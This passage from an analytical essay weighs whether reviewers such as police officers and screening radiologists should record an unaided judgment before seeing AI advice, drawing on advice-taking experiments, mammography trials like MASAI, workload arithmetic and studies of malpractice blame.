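In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) found an advantage for judging first when participants guessed people's ages from photographs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, one survey had 605 participants, who could earn a small bonus for a guess within three years of the truth. Half saw the advice before the photograph, and the others guessed first and could then revise. Everyone believed the advice was one person's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually sensible.

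The advice-first participants gave fewer answers close to the advice, which Rader and colleagues call the push-away effect. Suppose the advice is 40. A participant who has already guessed 41 sees the advice as confirmation and keeps that answer. A participant who starts from 40 looks at the face for reasons to go higher or lower, and answers 37 or 44. The advice-first participants were also less confident in the advice. In another of the five studies, they were more likely to judge it unfavorably and to look for other cues.

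Misleading advice had a different effect in an experiment with 1,232 participants. Some received an extreme age estimate, such as 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man, and those who saw it before judging anchored on it, which made them less accurate. Participants who judged first did better with both good and bad advice, although either order was better than no advice.

This contradicts Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel less than it appears to. The students who didn't know the food had no way to form their own opinion, while everyone in the age experiments saw the photograph before giving a final answer. An officer with a case file is like the people in the age experiments, because she also has evidence on which to base her own opinion.

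It also means that no single correction can convert a judge-first result into an AI-first one. If reviewers saw the software's output from the start, they might follow good advice less closely than in a judge-first test, and very bad advice might mislead them more.

### Estimating a first judgment without asking for it

Rader and colleagues could compare final answers between the two orders, but not how far each advice-first participant had moved. That requires a starting point, and asking for one might change the movement. Himmelstein and Budescu's solution is to leave out some of the first judgments on purpose and estimate them statistically, an approach known as a planned missing data design:

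1. The researchers randomly assign participants to groups. One group gives a first judgment on every item. Another does so on some items but sees the advice immediately on the rest.
2. Using the complete group, the researchers work out how first judgments on different items are related.
3. They use these relationships, together with each person's recorded first judgments, to estimate the missing ones. Each estimate is a range of plausible values rather than a single number.
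4. They compare the final judgments with the estimated first judgments and the advice, to find how often people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised, and how much weight they gave it when they compromised.
5. They compare these results with those of the complete group on the same items. Any difference beyond chance is measurement reactivity.

Suppose a participant's recorded calorie estimates tend to be 20% higher than other people's. If the complete group's average first estimate for a lasagna is 500 calories, hers was probably around 600. She sees advice of 800 and answers 720, so she seems to have moved about 120 of the 200 calories toward the advice, for a WOA of 0.6. Her starting point may have been quite different, and the method carries that uncertainty into the final results.

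The first judgment has to be omitted at random. If people could choose when to skip it, they might skip the items they found hardest, and the first judgments they did record would be a poor basis for estimating the missing ones.

The three-way model of declining, adopting and compromising also needs an adjustment when the first judgment is estimated. Normally a researcher can tell that someone declined the advice because their first and final judgments are identical. An estimated first judgment almost never matches the final one exactly, so Himmelstein and Budescu allow for a margin of error around it. They tested the method on simulated people whose behavior they had set, including groups who declined advice about 47.5% of the time and others who declined it about 2.5% of the time. The method reliably recovered the values for a group, but that doesn't mean it could recover the habits of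 one officer.

### Calorie estimates and probability forecasts

Himmelstein and Budescu tested this by showing people photographs from 40 meal-kit recipes and asking them to estimate the calories. 196 participants gave a first estimate for every recipe, 148 gave one for only some, and 52 gave none. The group that gave none was included to check whether giving some first estimates affected how people handled the other recipes.

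People who hadn't stated a first estimate changed their minds more often and gave the advice more weight. Himmelstein and Budescu conclude that people don't anchor on their prior opinion when nobody asks them to state it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's results suggest a weaker conclusion, since their participants seemed to favor opinions they had never written down. Both accounts could be partly right if an unstated opinion has some influence and stating it increases that influence.

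If the calorie result is typical, the judge-advisor procedure produces some of the egocentric discounting found in advice research. Having to state a first judgment lowers the WOA, while expecting advice slightly raises it.

The result from probability forecasts gives less support for leaving out the first-judgment question. In *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, a 2026 talk, Himmelstein and Budescu report that people who hadn't stated a first forecast showed "latent confirmation bias", a tendency to favor information that fit what they already believed, even though nobody had recorded that belief. Their forecasts were also less accurate. So stating a forecast first seems to have made people weigh the advice more fairly, whereas stating a calorie estimate made them more stubborn.

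The accuracy result is firmer than the finding of confirmation bias because it requires only the final forecasts and the actual outcomes. The confirmation bias finding also depends on estimated first forecasts and a model of how people use advice, which may be a weakness. *Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief* (Himmelstein, 2023) describes what is probably the same experiment, with forecasts of upcoming baseball games, and reports that an existing model of advice-taking fitted the results poorly.

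Himmelstein and Budescu suggest that people pushed away from advice in Rader and colleagues' experiments, but not in the calorie task, because they trusted their own knowledge more when guessing ages. The baseball forecasters could also have trusted their own knowledge more. If so, police officers and radiologists, who have good reason to trust their knowledge of their cases, may behave more like the baseball forecasters than the calorie guessers. But this explanation came after the results, and none of these experiments tested professionals.

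### An AI experiment with little sign of reactivity

In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to AI advice. Their participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chairs, bears and trucks. One group of 75 answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. Another group of 60 saw the suggestion from the start on three quarters of the images and worked without the AI on the rest.

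Those unaided answers showed how skilled each person was and how difficult each image was. From this the researchers estimated p, the probability that a given person would have classified a given image correctly alone. If s is the probability of switching to the AI's answer after a disagreement, then for images the AI got right,

probability of a correct final answer = p + (1 − p) × s

For example, if people would have been right 50% of the time alone, and are right 80% of the time when the AI is right, then s = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

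Estimated switching in the AI-first group followed the same pattern as observed switching in the judge-first group. Both groups switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when they had a more accurate AI. Final accuracy was also similar. With three AIs of increasing quality, it was 57%, 62% and 68% in the AI-first group and 56%, 61% and 65% in the judge-first group.

This is the best evidence here that asking for a first judgment can be harmless. However, Tejeda and colleagues' model assumes that people who see the AI's answer from the start still form their own answer and then keep it or swap it, which is part of what a test of reactivity should be used to check. The researchers also describe the two patterns of switching as qualitatively similar, with some numerical differences. The participants were good at recognizing everyday objects and learned the right answer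 after every image, so they could quickly work out when to trust the AI, whereas police officers rarely get such feedback.

### Applying a judge-first result to an AI-first workflow

Suppose the Spanish ministry tested its officers in a judge-first trial, found a mean WOA of 0.3, and went on showing VioGén's score first in daily work. The score's influence in daily work would be greater than 0.3 if officers behave like the calorie guessers, and might be smaller if they move their judgments away from sensible scores, but the trial alone can't show which.

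The same problem affects other measures that need a first judgment, including the measure of reliance that Guo and colleagues propose. If asking for that judgment changes what people do next, the results apply only to people who were asked. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) proposes measuring trust in an AI by how often people switch, but says the workflow's effect on their decisions is not entirely clear. Until that effect is clearer, the results apply only to the workflow in which they were collected.

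An agency could check for reactivity without statistical imputation by asking for a first rating in a random half of cases and comparing final decisions between the halves. If officers' final ratings match the software's in 95% of cases without a first rating and 88% of cases with one, asking lowered agreement by 7 percentage points, and the switch rate measured in the second group poorly describes how officers decide when they aren't asked. Equal rates would be some evidence that asking doesn't change decisions, although opposite effects in different cases could cancel out. Randomizing whole stations would be safer than randomizing individual cases, because officers asked for a first rating in some cases may carry the habit of forming one into the others.

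Judging first might change the advice too. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who have thought through a problem alone are more likely to reveal their conclusion when they ask for advice, which makes the advisor less independent. An officer who has just rated a case might tell a chatbot her rating, and the chatbot could then anchor on it, as the AI did in Everett and colleagues' trial.

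Much of this is not a problem if reviewers judge first in their daily work, because the effect of stating an answer is then part of the workflow that the agency wants to assess. Mars, for example, was considering both of the orders that Fogliato and colleagues tested. If the company adopted the judge-first order, the veterinary radiologists' reluctance to revise their answers would be part of how they work with the AI, and it should want to know about that. The same would apply in Spain if the ministry followed Agudo's advice and had officers rate each case before seeing the score.

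The reply holds for measuring how people respond to advice, but it doesn't make the first judgment a reliable record of what someone would have decided without the software. If officers routinely enter placeholders, their first ratings will be worse than their unaided work, and the agency will credit the software with improvements the officers could have made themselves. A short trial may not reveal this, because officers who know that researchers are studying their first ratings may take care over them for two weeks and stop once the extra step becomes routine. The agency would have to repeat the test after that point.

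## What does a first judgment cost in time, staff and liability?

An agency that collects first judgments pays for them mainly with its reviewers' time. Four costs can arise:

- the unaided assessment, if the reviewer wouldn't otherwise make one
- the second look, when the reviewer compares the advice with the first judgment
- data entry, because someone has to record the first judgment
- forgone savings, if the AI would have shortened the assessment or replaced it

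Few workflows involve all four. An officer who already reads the whole file before opening the software only has to write down a rating and reconsider it if the software disagrees. The veterinary radiologists at Mars took about as long per image whether they judged first or saw the AI's output from the start. The burden is much greater if the agency wants an additional reading, or if it had planned to let the AI do some of the work.

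### A budget for one radiologist

Breast screening provides some of the best figures on reading times. In an experiment in Gommers's Dutch doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), 12 radiologists took an average of 29.4 seconds to read a mammogram without AI and 30.8 seconds with it. The nine Dutch radiologists in another of her experiments read a median of 10,000 screening examinations a year.

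If each radiologist in a screening program reads 10,000 examinations a year at 29.4 seconds each, adding a complete unaided read of every examination to the normal one would take each radiologist about 82 more hours a year. Doing this for a random tenth of examinations would take about 8 hours.

Getting a first judgment takes the most time when it requires a complete extra read. If radiologists read each mammogram unaided and then turn on the AI's marks, the unaided read is part of their normal work, and the extra time goes into data entry and the second look. If recording a first judgment takes three seconds, recording 10,000 of them takes about 8 hours, as much time as a complete extra read of one examination in ten.

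Hiding the AI's rating would also add little reading time here. Radiologists spent 20.1 seconds on examinations rated low-risk when they could see the rating, and 25.1 seconds when they couldn't. If all 10,000 examinations were low-risk, hiding the rating would add about 14 hours a year. The real figure would probably be lower, because radiologists spent longer on examinations with fairly high scores when they could see the AI's output (47.2 seconds compared with 36.7).

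These times come from a test in which half the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Times also vary greatly between experiments. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites one in which radiologists took 146 seconds without AI and 149 with it. At 146 seconds each, 10,000 extra reads would take about 406 hours instead of 82, so an agency should time its own reviewers before setting a budget.

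Finding the staff may be harder than paying for the hours. According to Gommers, about 30 radiologists read some 4,000 Dutch screening examinations a day. Two radiologists read each examination, so each does almost 270 readings a day. At that rate, one more reading of every examination would require about 15 more radiologists working each day. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to sustain double reading because they lack experienced breast radiologists. Germany also requires two independent readers, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts that the workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women.

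### What an extra read would have cost in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) shows that a screening program can save radiologists' time by using an AI to decide how many of them read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of that group's total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others.

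The trial's latest publication is *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if it was diagnosed within two years of screening or before the next round. They found 1.55 missed cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that screening with AI was not substantially worse.

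An earlier paper on the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), reports that radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 versus 109,692). The table shows how that saving would have changed if the program had required an extra unaided read.

| Extra unaided reads in the AI group | Total readings | Compared with double reading |
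|---|---|---|
| None, as in the trial | 61,248 | 44% fewer |
| Examinations that scored 10 | 65,048 | 41% fewer |
| A random tenth | 66,552 | 39% fewer |
| Every examination | 114,291 | 4% more |

The trial saved readings by dropping the second radiologist, so an extra reading for every woman would have cancelled the saving. At 29.4 seconds per reading, the trial saved roughly 400 hours. But the researchers counted readings rather than measuring time, so the 44% reduction in readings may overstate or understate the reduction in radiologists' reading time.

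The program could have obtained unaided readings without adding any readings. Hernström and colleagues hid the AI's marks at first and told radiologists to turn them on at the end of each reading. But the radiologists could see the risk score throughout, in their worklist and beside the image. The researchers showed it deliberately, hoping that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on examinations they knew were low-risk and miss fewer cancers on those they knew were high-risk.

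Software could hide the score from radiologists and still use it to decide how many of them read each examination, so the number of readings would stay about the same. The screening program would also have to mix the worklists, because MASAI kept separate lists for single and double reading, and a radiologist who opened the double-reading list knew that the AI had rated every examination on it as high-risk. Hiding the score might reduce accuracy. The trial didn't test this, so nobody knows how much of the improvement in detection depended on radiologists seeing the score.

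Radiologists who saw the AI's scores did not follow them blindly. Their instructions were to recall every woman with a score in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Without first judgments, we can't tell how many of that 39% they would have recalled if they hadn't seen the scores.

Requiring a person to judge every case first would also prevent a larger saving, in which no radiologist reads the examinations that the AI classifies as normal with high confidence. Gommers describes a test by Verboom and colleagues in which the AI decided alone when it was certain and two radiologists read the rest. This cut the reading workload by nearly 40%, with similar numbers of recalls and detected cancers. She expects screening to move toward this approach, but MASAI doesn't show that it would be safe. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening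 results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Gommers says that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every mammogram.

### Cheaper ways to keep an unaided read

Some screening programs already combine fewer readings with a form of first judgment. In the Capital Region of Denmark, one radiologist reads each low-risk examination and two read each of the others. When the AI flags an examination as suspicious, radiologists are supposed to look at its marks only after making their own evaluation. According to Gommers, the number of readings fell by 34% and cancer detection rose by 17% after the program introduced AI. This was a comparison of two periods, so other changes may have contributed.

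In a German project, the software revealed a suspicious finding only if the radiologist had decided not to recall the woman, so second looks were limited to disagreements. This adds very little work, since most women have nothing suspicious on their mammograms. But the software also labeled examinations that it classified as normal with high confidence, so a radiologist could see its classification before judging.

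*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which radiologists never saw the AI's results during their own reading. Two radiologists and the AI assessed each examination independently, and any case that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus meeting. The AI increased cancer detection by nearly 7%, but it also led to 46% more consensus discussions, so the extra work came in meetings rather than in reading.

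The researchers also used the study's data to calculate results for one radiologist paired with the AI. This pair found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and led to 4% fewer recalls after consensus review. It needs half as many readings by radiologists, all of them unaided, so it looks like the best of the three designs for a program that wants independent human judgments with less staff time. It is weaker as a measure of deference because a panel decides disputed cases, so the results don't show how far any individual radiologist would move toward the AI.

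### How many cases does an agency need?

Collecting first judgments on only a sample of cases saves staff time, but the sample must be large because the most informative cases are rare. Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases and reviewers working alone would be right in 80% of those. Then only four cases in 100 can show whether a reviewer gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which is what relative self-reliance (RSR) measures. An agency would need 2,500 first judgments to get 100 such cases, and even then an RSR of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about ±0.08.

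A radiologist who reads 10,000 examinations a year and judges every case first would produce 2,500 first judgments in three months. Judging only a random tenth first would take two and a half years to produce as many. If each first judgment required a complete extra read, the total would be about 20 hours either way. Sampling therefore doesn't reduce the time needed per informative case. It spreads the work over a longer period, in which the agency may replace the software or the reviewer may change habits. Ten radiologists who each judged a tenth of their cases first would reach 2,500 in three months, but the result would describe the group rather than any one radiologist.

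Measuring a switch rate takes fewer cases because every initial disagreement counts toward it. If reviewers working alone would also be wrong in 10% of the cases the AI gets right, they disagree with it in 13.5% of all cases, and about 740 first judgments would include 100 disagreements.

Studying the cancers an AI misses takes far more unaided reads. In MASAI's AI group, about eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or in the next two years. Suppose an AI gives a low score to one in ten of those cancers, and a radiologist working alone would find half of the ones it misses. Then only four examinations in 10,000 would be informative, and collecting 100 of them would take 250,000 unaided reads, or 25 years' work for one Dutch radiologist. The Dutch national program, which screened about 874,000 women in 2024, could do it in just under three years by sampling a tenth of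 examinations.

The alternative is a test with closed cases. If the AI was wrong in half of them, 250 cases would be enough to yield 100 in which the reviewer was right and the AI wrong. The unaided reads would take about two hours at the Dutch pace. The Nottingham study used a similar proportion of errors. But reviewers who notice that the AI is wrong half the time will probably trust it less than they do at work.

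### Every case, a random sample or high-risk cases

An agency has three main ways to collect first judgments in live work. The table assumes 10,000 cases a year, 29.4 seconds for each complete extra read, and the same share of high-risk cases as in MASAI.

| | Every case | A random tenth | High-risk cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgments a year | 10,000 | 1,000 | 720 |
| Extra hours | 82 | 8 | 6 |
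| Can estimate | Each reviewer's switch rate and RSR | The same measures for a group, and whether asking changes decisions | How reviewers respond to high scores |
| Cannot estimate | Whether asking changes decisions | One reviewer's RSR within a year | How reviewers respond when the AI wrongly gives a low score |

The agency can check for measurement reactivity only if it collects first judgments in a random sample of cases and compares the final decisions in those cases with the final decisions in the rest. But if judging first helps reviewers catch errors, sampling protects only a tenth of the people affected.

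Asking for a first judgment only in high-risk cases seems sensible, because those decisions matter most and the AI's false alarms are concentrated there. In MASAI, 3,800 women had a score of 10. Even if every cancer in the AI group had been among them, nearly nine in ten of them would have been healthy. Hospitals can therefore use these cases to learn whether reviewers resist false alarms without much extra work.

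Requesting a first judgment only when the software's own score is high has two serious problems. The request reveals that the score is high, so the judgment is no longer unaided. The agency also learns nothing about dangerous cases that the AI rates as safe. VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low, so under this rule nobody would have asked the officer for a first rating.

The agency can avoid the first problem by defining high-risk cases without the AI, for example by asking for a first judgment whenever a woman reports threats with a weapon. It can reduce both problems by also sampling cases with lower scores. With 720 high-risk cases and 720 chosen at random from the other 9,280, the analyst would count each lower-scoring case about 13 times to restore the right proportions. A request would still hint at a high score, because half of all requests would concern high scores, compared with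 7% of cases overall. For most agencies, I think a plain random sample is the better start, with a test on closed cases to cover the rare errors.

### What radiologists do with the second look

Radiologists don't seem to mind starting without the AI's marks. All nine in Gommers's experiment on display modes wanted AI support, and seven preferred to turn on the marks themselves. Three of the seven would also have preferred to request the AI's overall category. But choosing when to see the advice is more pleasant than having to record an answer first, and the veterinary radiologists who had to do that seemed less willing to use the AI in their daily work.

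Busy people may not use the advice at all once they have made up their minds. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. They observed them for more than 500 hours over ten months and recorded over 1,000 cases. The departments used AI tools to look for lung cancer and breast cancer and to estimate the maturity of children's bones. In all three, radiologists formed their own view before they looked at the AI's result, and the two usually differed.

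Only the lung specialists regularly took the AI's result into account. When it marked a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighboring images, changed the contrast and checked earlier scans. They sometimes changed their diagnosis or overruled the AI, but they felt more certain afterward. One doctor found three unexpected marks on a scan, rejected one and added the other two to the report.

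After a brief look, the breast specialists mostly dismissed AI marks that contradicted them. Each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. One called the AI "just another step". The bone specialists looked again at the same X-ray and reference book, and rarely changed their minds.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: how much the AI reduced radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could check. A lung CT scan has many images to check, while a bone assessment relies on a single X-ray. The study can't show whether the breast specialists were wrong to dismiss the AI, because the researchers lacked full data on patients' outcomes. It also had no group that saw the AI's result first, so judging first may not be why the specialists ignored it.

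Still, the study suggests that budgeting only for the first judgment is risky. Radiologists in all three departments spent extra time because of the AI, even on simple cases. If a hospital pays for an unaided read but leaves no time to investigate disagreements, the switch rate will probably be low, as much because of haste as independent judgment.

### Who gets the blame when the AI was right?

A reviewer who overrules an AI may also worry about being sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

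In a further experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether radiologists are blamed less if they read the scan before seeing the AI's result. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers asked 282 people to read about a patient with a brain bleed. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, both before and after.

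In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 106 of the 142 people (74.7%) who read about a case with a single reading sided against the radiologist, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read about a case with two readings. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

This experiment measures perceived blame, not accuracy, because the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and the patient came to the same harm. Participants may have given credit for the independent first reading or just for looking twice. The experiment can't separate these because in neither version did the radiologist look twice after seeing the AI's result. Participants also judged a short written case, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it.

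Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement can be used against them. A radiologist who orders another scan just to be safe passes the cost on to the patient. A judge-first test would count that scan as a switch to the AI's answer, even if the radiologist's opinion of the evidence had not changed. A recorded first reading could reduce this kind of deference if it makes disagreement less risky.

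The record could also work against the radiologist. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists to make errors they had avoided without it. Suppose a radiologist first reports a bleed, sees that the AI found nothing, and withdraws the finding. If the bleed was real, the file would show that the radiologist had the right answer and gave it up. The mock jurors didn't consider such a case, so we don't know how harshly they would judge it. Radiologists who feared that outcome might keep their first judgments vague or refuse to change them, either of which would make the measurements less useful.
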